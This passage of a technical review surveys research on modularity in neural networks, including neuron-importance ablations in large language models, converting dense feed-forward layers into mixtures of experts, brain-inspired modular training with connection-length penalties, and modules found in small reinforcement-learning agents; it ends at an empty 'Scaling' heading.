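Learning a mask for every weight would take a lot of compute in a model with a hundred billion weights. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, estimated the importance of each feed-forward neuron instead. They studied six models from 2024 and early 2025, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. None of the models has built-in experts.

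The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain. Each task consists of paired prompts with different right answers, such as "The keys on the table" (followed by "are") and "The key on the table" (followed by "is"). A neuron's score on a pair is

$$(z^{\text{original}} - z^{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

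where $z$ is its activation and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the other one. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.2, its score is 0.3. Swapping in the second activation should then lower the model's preference for "are" by about 0.3. A neuron that notices the plural but has no influence on the verb scores zero.

For each task, Han and colleagues added up the scores over all pairs and selected the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model. They measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number that either task uses. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

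They then ablated one task's neurons while the model did a different task. They replaced each neuron's activation with the one it would have had on the alternative prompt, rather than switching the neuron off. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
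| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the loss was 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them. Formal reasoning has so many tasks that it accounts for about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within domains would be about 19 points. Several of the arithmetic tasks differ only in whether they use digits or words, which makes some of the overlap less surprising. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant.

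The ablations are also harsher than removing the neurons, because the swapped activations push the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to zero in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the within-domain loss fell from 32.9 to 6.2 points for formal reasoning and from 19.6 to 8.5 for language. The selective pattern remained, but the model kept most of its performance without these neurons. Selecting more neurons also makes the division between domains less clear. With the top 5% for each task, the overlap is 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

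The domains could also differ simply because their prompts use different words. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks automatically by neuron overlap and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best measure of similarity in meaning between the prompts scored 0.39. GPT-2, a small model that fails the reasoning tasks, showed little division beyond the one between language and everything else. This suggests that the finer division is related to solving the tasks, although GPT-2 differs from the other models in many other ways.

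### Reuse and the choice of unit

Language models seem to reuse some of their components. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. A circuit here is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that suffices for one behaviour. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar, but the circuit for spelling out a sum without solving it was different. Arithmetic circuits were also largely separate from those for grammar.

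This is consistent with the double-addition result. Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depended more on whether two functions had the same inputs and outputs than on whether the functions were similar, and in a transformer all text enters and leaves through the same channels. They also point out that a transformer can reuse a multiplier for the two products in $a \times b + c \times d$, because it can compute both in the same layer, but for $a \times b \times c$ it needs a second multiplier in a later layer.

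How specialised a model looks depends on the size of the parts examined. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that two different tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of the attention heads in their circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared large and small parts on six tasks in five models. When circuits were made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, ablating another task's circuit harmed a task about as much as ablating its own. When circuits were made of single neurons, the harm was much more specific to the task, so two tasks can depend on the same block but on different neurons inside it.

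A different problem with single neurons is that the important ones vary between examples of the same task. Li and Subramani selected the most important 10% of neurons separately for each example of a task, and defined the task's circuit as the neurons selected in at least half of the examples. These made up a median of only about 4% of the neurons selected for any one example. Han and colleagues add up scores over all examples, so their top neurons may be important on average without forming a mechanism that the model uses every time. The scoring method also matters, since the neurons that two standard methods selected for the same task overlapped by only 16%.

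### Functions chosen in advance

With masks and scores, researchers can find only functions they have already named, as in the search by Saha and colleagues. Han and colleagues' automatic grouping recovered the four domains, but they had collected the tasks to represent those domains.

The search also finds a set of neurons for almost any function, since every task has a top 0.1% of neurons. A mask trained only on sums that involve carrying a digit would keep some weights whether or not the network has a separate module for carrying. Inverting the mask to remove those weights would help to check. If they form a module, the network should still do sums without carrying but fail at sums with it. But if the network has a spare copy of the carrying weights, it might still do both, and the test would miss a real module.

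## Splitting a trained transformer into experts

Researchers can also divide a trained transformer without naming any functions in advance. They group the neurons in each feed-forward block by when they fire and treat each group as an expert. This turns the model into a mixture of experts without changing its original weights. Most researchers do this to save computation, but the groups are also candidate modules.

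### An exact rewriting

Let $w_j$ be the input weights of hidden neuron $j$ and $v_j$ its output weights. Leaving out the bias terms, which are constants, a feed-forward block with $d$ hidden neurons computes

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \sigma(w_j \cdot x)\,v_j$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, such as a ReLU. Each neuron's term depends on the input and on that neuron's own weights, but not on any other hidden neuron, so we can add the terms in any order. If we divide the neurons into groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$, then

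$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} E_i(x), \qquad E_i(x) = \sum_{j \in G_i} \sigma(w_j \cdot x)\,v_j$$

This is the mixture-of-experts formula with every router weight equal to one. It is exact for any grouping, including a random one, so it is not evidence that the block contains modules. It becomes an approximation only when a router skips some of the groups.

Suppose a block has four neurons, which contribute 3, 2, 0.1 and 0 in the same direction for some token. The full output is 5.1. If the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, skipping the second group loses 0.1, or 2% of the output. If they are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, skipping the second group loses 2, or 39%.

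For another token, the contributions might be 2, 0, 3 and 0.1. Now {1, 3} and {2, 4} is the better grouping, because skipping {2, 4} loses only 2%, while the first grouping loses at least 39% whichever group the router skips. A useful grouping therefore has to combine neurons that fire together on many different inputs, and a network may not have such a grouping.

### MoEfication

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, tried this on T5, a family of language models that use ReLUs. In a T5-Large model they had fine-tuned on a specific task, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons. Skipping an inactive neuron doesn't change the model's output, so a router that could predict which neurons will be active would save a lot of computation.

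They divided each block into groups of 32 neurons, which gave between 64 and 512 groups per layer depending on the size of the model. One method uses a version of k-means that makes clusters of equal size to group neurons with similar input weights, since these should respond to similar inputs. Spectral clustering instead groups neurons that are strongly connected to one another.

The other method groups neurons by co-activation. For each input that activates both neurons in a pair, it multiplies their activations and adds the product to the pair's running total. For example, activations of 3 and 2 add 6. A graph-partitioning algorithm then looks for groups with as little co-activation between them as possible.

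The router is a small network that uses the block's input to predict each group's total activation. The model then runs only the groups with the highest predictions. Zhang and colleagues also tested an ideal router, which computes every activation first and picks the groups with the highest totals. It saves no computation, but it shows how much of the error comes from the grouping and how much from bad predictions.

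The table gives the accuracy of T5-Large when it runs 20% of its feed-forward neurons. In SST-2 the model judges whether a film review is positive, in MNLI it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and RACE tests reading comprehension.

| Grouping | Router | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | – | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Random | ideal | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |
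| Random | trained | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| By weights | ideal | 95.5% | 88.8% | 80.9% |
| By weights | trained | 95.9% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| By co-activation | ideal | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| By co-activation | trained | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |

With the ideal router, even random groups lose little accuracy, so most of the saving at this level doesn't depend on finding functional groups. On average, an input activates only about 80 to 100 of the 4,096 neurons in a T5-Large block. The router can select about 26 of the 128 groups, which is enough to include many of the most active neurons even if they are scattered. The grouping matters more with the trained router, where grouping neurons by co-activation raises accuracy on RACE from 75.0% to 79.0%. This is probably because a group's total activation is easier to predict when its neurons respond to the same things.

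Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. T5-XLarge kept nearly 98% of its original performance on SST-2 and MNLI with 10% of its neurons, while T5-Small needed 30–40%. Across ten datasets, running 20% of T5-Large's neurons lowered the average score by 1.5 points, and retraining the output weights reduced the drop to 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small mixture of experts from scratch and compared it with one converted from an ordinary model. When both ran half of their experts, the converted model had a slightly lower loss (3.02 compared with 3.09).

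There is less evidence about what the experts do. In T5-Small, the router chose some experts for more than 80% of inputs and others for less than 10%. Inputs sent to a rarely used expert resembled one another, but inputs sent to an often used expert were no more alike than inputs sent to different experts. This suggests that the model has a few general experts and many specialised ones, though nobody checked what the specialised ones were for.

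### Do the groups match functions?

Two years later, much of the same team tested this in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They used 576 yes/no distinctions to score every neuron in the part of T5 that processes the input text. Of these distinctions, 529 were between two senses of a word, 39 were between true and false facts of a certain kind, and eight came from standard language tasks such as SST-2.

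A neuron's activation for a sentence is its highest activation on any token. The neuron's score is the average precision, which measures how well these activations separate positive examples from negative ones. Suppose there are two positive and two negative sentences, and the neuron's activations rank them positive, negative, positive, negative. The precision is 1 at the first positive sentence and 2/3 at the second, because two of the three sentences so far are positive. The average precision is therefore 0.83. Because a neuron that stays inactive for positive examples is just as informative, they also scored the reversed ranking and kept the higher result. They describe a score of 0.5 as useless and 1 as perfect.

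For each distinction, they selected the top 1% of neurons in each layer. They then divided each layer into 16 groups with MoEfication, but used the groups only as labels and left the model unchanged. A group counted as a functional expert for word senses, facts or tasks if it contained significantly more of the selected neurons than expected by chance. The "concentration" in the table is the share of selected neurons that fall in functional experts, divided by the share that would fall there if they were spread evenly. It is set to zero when there are no functional experts, so random groups can score below 1.

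| Function | Functional experts, random groups | Functional experts, MoEfication | Concentration, random groups | Concentration, MoEfication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 25.2% | 33.8% | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Facts | 6.1% | 21.4% | 1.03 | 2.69 |
| Tasks | 0.7% | 12.0% | 0.22 | 3.28 |

The groups match functions better than random groups, although the difference in the number of functional experts is small for word senses. A quarter of random groups pass the word-sense test because a neuron that separates one pair of senses often separates others too. The test counts such a neuron many times, so any group that contains it may pass. Comparing the groups with random ones is thus more informative than the significance test alone. The match is weaker still for individual distinctions. On average, fewer than 4% of the T5 groups had an unusual number of neurons for a given word pair, kind of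 fact or task, compared with 0.1% of random groups.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on Switch Transformer, which has experts from the start of training. Between 22% and 35% of its experts were functional, depending on the function. Its concentrations were 1.5 to 1.6, lower than T5's.

### Disturbing the experts

To test whether the model needs these experts, they divided the last four layers of T5 more finely, into 96 groups each, and added random noise to the groups whose neurons scored highest on four tasks. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in those layers, or about 3% of the groups in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. When they disturbed more than 6%, accuracy fell further than when they added noise to the same number of individually high-scoring neurons.

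The model evidently relies on these groups, but accuracy also collapsed on five datasets that the researchers had not used to choose them. This reveals little about what the groups do, because damaging any part that every task depends on would have the same effect. The researchers could have tested for a double dissociation by choosing groups for one task at a time and checking whether the model could still do the other tasks. They also didn't add noise to randomly chosen groups as a control, so some of the damage may come from disturbing neurons that normally fire together, whatever those neurons do. Noise is also harsher than switching neurons off, because it activates neurons that would otherwise be silent.

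In the Switch Transformer experiment, the router in the last four layers could use either only a task's functional experts or only an equal number of other experts, and the model was then trained briefly on the task. The functional experts did better on all seven tasks, averaging 74.5% compared with 72.8%. Nearly half of the total difference came from MNLI. So the functional experts are better suited to the tasks, but after a little training the other experts do almost as well.

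### When the groups appear

Zhang and colleagues then trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. At each save, they ranked the experts by how well they made each distinction and measured the ranking's correlation with the previous one. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts, compared with about 75% for individual neurons.

Noise reduction from averaging over many neurons does not alone explain why experts settle sooner, because random groups also average over many neurons and their rankings settled more slowly. The researchers conclude that training first fixes a rough division of labour and then the details within each group. This is plausible for the two models they trained, both fairly small by current standards. They obtained T5's groups from the final model, so the early copies show when those groups settled, but these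 copies could have had other groupings that later disappeared.

### Conversions in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly used such groups to improve performance or efficiency. In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) fine-tuned standard models as mixtures of experts without adding parameters. *Spectral-MoE* (2026) distinguishes fast conversion methods, which group neurons by a fixed rule, from slower ones, which learn the grouping through training. Its own method learns how many experts to run in each layer for each token, within a fixed total.

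Most current language models use gated linear units, where a second set of input weights produces a gate that multiplies each neuron's activation. Each neuron still has its own term in the sum, so the layer can still be rewritten exactly as a sum of experts. But the activations are rarely exactly zero, so skipping a neuron usually changes the layer's output.

In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) grouped the neurons of two such models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by the activations of their gates on 42 tasks. They measured how specialised a neuron is by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its average activations on each task divided by the mean of those averages. A neuron with averages of 2, 2 and 2 on three tasks scores 0, and one with 6, 0 and 0 scores 1.41. The most specialised neurons were in the middle layers, while those in the first and last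 layers tended to be active on every task. Related tasks also activated similar sets of specialised neurons.

The conversion puts each layer's most active neurons into a shared expert that always runs, and clusters the rest into experts that the router can skip. The shared expert can contain up to 70% of a layer's neurons. A group that large is hardly easier to describe than the whole layer, although the split may represent the layer accurately.

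Zhao and colleagues' main experiments measure performance. Without further training, skipping 25% of the neurons, in groups chosen by a router, lowered the average score on five benchmarks from 72.8 to 60.4 for Llama3-8B and from 75.2 to 67.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. When they instead chose neurons individually for each token, by the size of their gate activations, they could skip 50% and still score 68.2 and 72.9. So both models can do without many neurons on any given token, but those neurons don't divide cleanly into groups that a router can skip together. Some of the loss may come from the router, which has to choose groups without first computing every gate. MoEfication lost much less performance while skipping far more neurons, but it had trained routers and used ReLU models already fine-tuned for each task.

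Further training recovers some of the performance lost when the router skips most of the neurons. After training on 200 billion tokens, a converted Qwen2.5-7B that used a quarter of its feed-forward neurons scored 63.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 72.5 for the original. But this training changes the weights, so studying the final experts may no longer reveal much about how the original model worked.

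*DOT-MoE* (2026) learns the groups and the router together. As evidence of specialisation, it presents a two-dimensional map of the experts' outputs in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where each expert's outputs form a separate cluster. This is weak evidence, because experts with different output weights would produce different outputs even if they all received the same inputs. The router also uses the experts fairly evenly in most layers, but that doesn't imply specialisation.

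In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) asked whether a mixture of experts could imitate a dense layer. He trained new experts to reproduce the outputs of the middle feed-forward layer in three small language models. In two of them, a mixture sometimes matched an ordinary network with eight times as many active neurons. The advantage nearly disappeared when he replaced the layer's real inputs with random Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance.

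Boix-Adsera's explanation is that real activations combine a few directions from a large dictionary, much as the superposition hypothesis proposes. If every input lies along exactly one of 1,000 perpendicular directions, a mixture can copy the input with 1,000 single-neuron experts and run only the one that matches, while an ordinary network would need all 1,000 neurons for every input. Gaussian inputs have no such structure, and he proves that a mixture with too few active neurons can't copy them accurately unless it has an enormous number of possible expert combinations.

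This is good evidence that the layer's computation is sparse on real text, but it doesn't show that the layer's own neurons form groups, because the experts are new neurons. Each expert is also only one neuron, and each mixture has 10,000 or 100,000 of them, so a person would still have a great many parts to describe.

None of these results shows what a particular expert does, although *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) does decompose dense layers with the aim of interpretability. A useful test for any conversion would be to describe each expert and score the description's accuracy, as *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) does for models that have experts from the start.

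### Separate within a layer, mixed across layers

Hidden neurons in the same feed-forward block never connect to one another, so even randomly chosen groups have no weights between them. Removing one expert from a layer subtracts exactly that expert's contribution from the layer's output and leaves the other experts in the layer unaffected.

The next layer is different. Every expert reads the token's whole list of numbers and adds its output to the same list. Ignoring attention, the list after one layer is

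$$x' = x + \sum_{i=1}^{k} E_i(x)$$

and every expert in the next layer receives $x'$, which mixes the contributions of all the experts before it. Attention then spreads the mixture to other tokens.

Suppose experts A and B each add 1 to the list, in different places, and a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ from those two numbers. Its activation is 1 with both experts and 0 if either is removed, so each expert seems responsible for the whole result. Although A and B are completely separate within their layer, describing either one alone can't explain the later neuron.

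With 128 experts per layer, T5-Large has 128 × 128 = 16,384 possible connections between the experts of two neighbouring layers. An expert can also affect much later layers, since its output stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it. MoEfication and *ExpertWeaver* group each layer's neurons separately, so neither method is designed to produce experts that interact with only a few others. Boix-Adsera distinguishes the sparse structure he finds inside single layers from circuits, which connect parts of different layers.

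To find a module that spans several layers, a researcher could multiply one expert's output weights by a later expert's input weights and look for pairs of experts with a strong connection. This would be only a first estimate, because it does not account for which signals occur or whether they cancel.

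## Brain-inspired modular training

Modules that span several layers would be easier to find if training put their neurons next to one another. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) try to do this with brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which gives every neuron a position in space and penalises long connections. Long connections are a disadvantage in a brain too, because they use energy, take up room and delay signals.

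The biological idea predates brain-inspired modular training. *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, a sequel to the 1991 work on gated experts, examined whether some of the brain's modular organisation arises during development. Other researchers later evolved tiny networks with a penalty for connections. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, which adjusts all the weights a little at a time.

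### Why ordinary training ignores position

In a fully connected network, swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes neither the outputs nor the L1 and L2 penalties. Ordinary training therefore doesn't favor placing related neurons side by side, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this symmetry is why artificial networks are less modular than brains.

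The argument explains why modules are hard to see better than it explains why they might be absent. Reordering neurons doesn't change which ones are connected, so a network with two unconnected halves still has them after someone shuffles its neurons, and a clustering algorithm could recover them. A length penalty makes modules easier to see, but it also favours groups of neurons that connect mostly to each other, because each neuron has only a few close neighbours and connecting it to many others incurs a large penalty.

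### The penalty and the swaps

In the two-dimensional version, each layer is a row of evenly spaced neurons, and neighbouring rows are a distance $y$ apart. The length of the connection between neurons at horizontal positions $x_j$ and $x_k$ is $d_{jk} = |x_j - x_k| + y$. The loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\sum d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}| + \sum y\,|b_k|\Big)$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction error, the first sum covers all the weights, the second covers the bias terms, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the rows had no width, all connections would be equally long and the penalty would be ordinary L1 regularisation.

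Gradient descent alone can leave long connections in place. To move a neuron's job across the layer, it would have to grow new weights in one place while shrinking the old ones in another, and the network might do worse partway through. So every 200 training steps, BIMT also tries exchanging neurons:

1. Score each neuron in a layer by the total absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights.
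2. Take the $k$ neurons with the highest scores, where $k$ was 6 for the formulas below and 30 for most other tasks.
3. For each one, work out how the penalty would change if it traded places with each other neuron in its layer.
4. Make the trade that lowers the penalty most, if any does.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, with each pair at positions 0 and 1 in its own row and the rows 1 apart. Input A, at position 0, connects with a weight of 2 to the hidden neuron at position 1, which connects with a weight of 3 to output A, at position 0. Input B, at position 1, connects with a weight of 1 to the hidden neuron at position 0, which connects with a weight of 4 to output B, at position 1. Each of the four connections has a length of 2, so the penalty is 2 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 4) = 20.

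Swapping the hidden neurons reduces every length to 1 and the penalty to 10. With ReLUs, an input of 5 at A gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 at output A both before and after the swap. The L1 penalty is also 10 in both cases, so it would not favor the swap.

### Formulas

Liu and colleagues first trained networks to compute formulas. One network had two outputs, $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$, which have no inputs in common, and BIMT split the network into two separate parts. Another had to output $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$. After training, one of its layers had only three active neurons, one for each square. Reusing the squares is easier than the reuse required in the double-addition task, because the outputs need the same result rather than the same operation on different numbers.

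A third network computed the distance $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_3-x_4)^2}$. The only active neuron in one layer closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

These networks are sparse enough to write out by hand. They use the activation function $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and Liu and colleagues found that the first network computes a square roughly as

$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x)$$

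This gives 0.98 at $x = 1$ and 0.83 at $x = -1$, so the method is readable but not very exact.

The table gives averages over five runs for all eight tasks. $Q$ is Newman's modularity score, and rearranging the neurons cannot raise it.

| Task | $Q$, ordinary | $Q$, L1 | $Q$, BIMT | Performance, ordinary | Performance, BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate formulas | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 | loss 0.0052 | loss 0.0074 |
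| Shared squares | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 | loss 0.000011 | loss 0.000080 |
| Distance | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 | loss 0.00012 | loss 0.0013 |
| Two crescents of points | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 | 100% | 100% |
| Regression from an example | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 | loss 0.000078 | loss 0.00018 |
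| MNIST digits | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 | 98.5% | 98.2% |

For the distance formula, the loss rose about elevenfold, but the typical error was still only about 0.04 on values between 0 and 2.8.

### Arithmetic and digits

In modular addition, the network adds two numbers from 0 to 58, and the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 59. After training with BIMT, the drawing of the network looked like a tree with three roots. The network represented the numbers as points on a circle in two of the roots, which suits a sum that wraps around, and as points in the shape of a bow tie in the third.

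Removing any one of these three modules reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The results fit better with each module supplying part of the evidence, which the output adds up, than with the majority vote to which Liu and colleagues compare the modules. If each module could find the answer alone, a majority vote should survive the loss of one. Either way, the modules all work on the same sum and don't have different jobs that a person could name.

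The details also vary from run to run. Liu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights, and the connections in the later layers were quite different, although the modules were mostly in the same places. The module count also varied with the random seed and was usually an odd number.

The permutation task shows the risk of reading too much into a network that looks simple. The network had to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of four objects, and only nine of its embedding neurons, which represent the inputs, stayed active. One was easy to interpret because it was positive for even permutations and negative for odd ones. Nine is also the number of entries in the 3 × 3 matrices that group theory uses to describe these permutations, but the network does not seem to have simply learned those matrices. When Liu and colleagues tried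 to map the matrices to the learned representation with a linear transformation, the best fit left 56% of the learned representation's squared size unexplained. They think the network may have combined several representations instead.

The network trained on MNIST had its neurons arranged in three dimensions to preserve the layout of the image. During training, it stopped using the pixels at the edges, which are always blank, and the outputs for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other. Most of the large weights in the middle layer were negative, which suggests that the network recognises a digit partly by the absence of certain patterns. None of these results shows a module with its own function.

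### Which ingredients matter

On the three formula tasks and modular addition, L1 regularisation alone accounts for 71% to 82% of the increase in $Q$. The positions and swaps contribute more on permutations and MNIST, where L1 has little effect. The table doesn't include shuffled copies like those of Filan and colleagues, so some of the increase may come from sparsity alone.

Liu and colleagues compared combinations of BIMT's ingredients on one small task, computing $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$. L1 alone gave a sparse network without clear modules. Adding either the length penalty or the swaps made the network easier to read, and adding both, which is full BIMT, gave the simplest drawing, with two parallel modules. Full BIMT had a higher error than an ordinary network but a lower one than L1 alone. But when they pruned the networks, the length penalty without swaps did as well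 as full BIMT. The swaps seem to have done more to simplify the drawing than to make the network sparse.

### From a tidy drawing to a function

In these drawings, each line's thickness is proportional to the size of its weight relative to the largest weight in its layer. Every weight is drawn, but the lines for small weights are too thin to see. Yet a hundred weights at 1% of the maximum could together carry as much signal as the largest weight.

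A tidy drawing therefore shows that the strong connections are few and short, but not that each group of neurons has a single function. The penalty could even favor neurons with two functions, since one such neuron may need fewer connections than two neurons with one function each.

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, tested whether neurons with similar functions end up close together. They trained a recurrent network with 400 hidden neurons, arranged in a 20 × 20 grid, on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with animals. The tasks share subtasks, so the network could usefully reuse groups of neurons. After training, about 100 neurons mattered. The researchers grouped these by how much their activity varied during each task, without using their positions, and then checked where each group was in the grid.

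They called a neuron isolated if none of its eight neighbours belonged to its group, and measured how widely each group was spread. For comparison, they shuffled the important neurons 10,000 times. Networks trained with BIMT had significantly fewer isolated neurons than their shuffled versions, and their groups were more compact. Networks trained with L1 or without a penalty looked no different from their shuffled versions.

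The L1 result was almost guaranteed, because the L1 loss doesn't depend on where neurons are. The BIMT result is more informative. Its penalty pulls connected neurons together without using any information about their functions, so the compact groups suggest that neurons with similar functions also tend to be connected to one another or to the same neighbours. But *Growing Brains* reports no ablations, so we don't know whether removing one group would damage only the tasks that use it.

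At similar levels of sparsity, BIMT was more accurate than L1 when the neurons were arranged in a grid. The two were about equally accurate when the neurons were in a single line, and also on a harder set of 84 tasks.

### Automatic circuit discovery

If BIMT puts related neurons together, it might also help algorithms that search for circuits. Nainani (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using MNIST networks trained in five ways, from no penalty to full BIMT.

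The search used activation patching. To look for neurons that detect circles, Nainani ran a network on a 3 and an 8, then copied one neuron's activation from the run on the 8 into the run on the 3. If this moved the outputs towards those for an 8, he added the neuron to the circuit. He did the same with 5 and 6, and used pairs such as 9 and 4 to look for neurons that detect straight lines. The output gap in the table measures how far the circuit's outputs are from the full network's, so lower is better.

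| Training | Output gap, circles | Output gap, lines | Search time, circles | Connections absent from circuit, circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s | 86.4% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s | 95.5% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 94.8 s | 96.3% |
| L1 and length | 1.80 | 1.47 | 94.3 s | 98.2% |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s | 98.6% |

BIMT gave the best circuits for circles, although the circuit's accuracy on 3s and 8s was only 0.9 percentage points higher than with L1 (97.0% compared with 96.1%). For lines, the difference in output gap between BIMT and L1 was well within the margin of error. Some of the very large gap for ordinary networks may arise because larger weights produce larger outputs.

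The search took only about 2% less time than for an ordinary network, although Nainani describes the discovery as significantly faster. The small difference is unsurprising, since the search still has to try every neuron. The labels are also uncertain. An 8 has strokes on the left that a 3 lacks, so neurons that respond to those strokes would pass the test for circles. Nainani warns that the training might squeeze so many features into the remaining neurons that they all become polysemantic, and calls this the biggest threat to interpretability.

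### Modules for moving around

The best evidence of separate functions comes from reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions that earn a reward. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to move around a grid. In one task, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In another, it had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. A third version added a third dimension.

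They changed the penalty for each weight to $\log((d - d_s)|w| + 1)$, where $d$ is the length of the connection and $d_s$ is a constant. If $d - d_s$ is 1, the total penalty is 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39 for two weights of 1, but only log 3 ≈ 1.10 for one weight of 2. An L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases. The new penalty therefore favours a few large weights over many small ones. They then removed the smallest weights and continued training without the penalty.

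With a strong enough penalty, the networks separated into one module for each axis of movement. The swaps also placed inputs near the matching actions, with horizontal coordinates near "left" and "right". In the key task, both modules still needed information about which key was the target.

To find the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues adapted the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with a high $Q$. The standard version often cut a module in two between layers. Theirs merges neighbouring groups for as long as this improves the sum of two scores:

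- **Isolation** is the share of the weight attached to a module that stays inside it, averaged over the modules.
- **Alignment** compares these groups with groups based on how the neurons' activations correlate. It is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance.

As the penalty increased from its weakest to its strongest setting, average isolation rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and alignment from 0.24 to 0.83. The algorithm searches for groups that score well on these measures, which inflates the scores. With the standard algorithm, which doesn't search for such groups, isolation still rose from 0.53 to 0.80 and alignment from 0.17 to 0.38.

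They then tested the modules by setting all the parameters in one of them to −50, which more or less disables it. The table shows the results for a network trained on the key task with a strong penalty.

| Module disabled | Up or down moves | Left or right moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| First | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Second | 97% | 3% | 39% |

This is a double dissociation, and the modules are easy to name. With a weaker penalty, the separation was less clean. Disabling one module still reduced up and down moves from 50% to 5%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves only from 50% to 28%.

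The intervention is blunt, however. The modules extend to the output neurons, so setting everything to −50 probably suppresses a module's own actions directly, whatever the rest of it computes. A more informative test is whether the remaining modules still produce good moves. Soligo and colleagues argue that they do, because the share of moves that end in failure doesn't rise. But in the three-dimensional task, the agent made far more moves that ended in neither success nor failure. Before the intervention, up and down moves led to success more than three times as often as to failure. With the forward/backward module disabled, they led to failure nearly twice as often as to success. Some of this decline was unavoidable because the agent could no longer reach many of the goals, so the results don't settle whether the remaining modules still work well.

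By the time modules appeared, the average reward had fallen by less than 1% in the key task but by 11% and 13% in the two obstacle tasks. As the penalty increased, the networks in the obstacle tasks relied more on the goal and less on the obstacles, until they used only the goal. These networks were easier to read partly because they no longer responded to the obstacles, which were the difficult part of the task.

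In further comparisons, both the length penalty and the swaps increased isolation, but only the length penalty improved alignment. The swaps helped preserve performance in sparse networks, probably because they let important connections become shorter and so incur a smaller penalty.

Soligo and colleagues also used the drawings to examine a flaw in a network trained to play Pong. The network had learned a single module, with strong connections from the position of the opponent's paddle. This opponent always follows the ball, so the network had learned to rely on its paddle, a shortcut that might fail against a different player. Other researchers had already noticed the flaw, but here it was visible in the weights. Networks retrained without that input played almost as well.

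### Scaling

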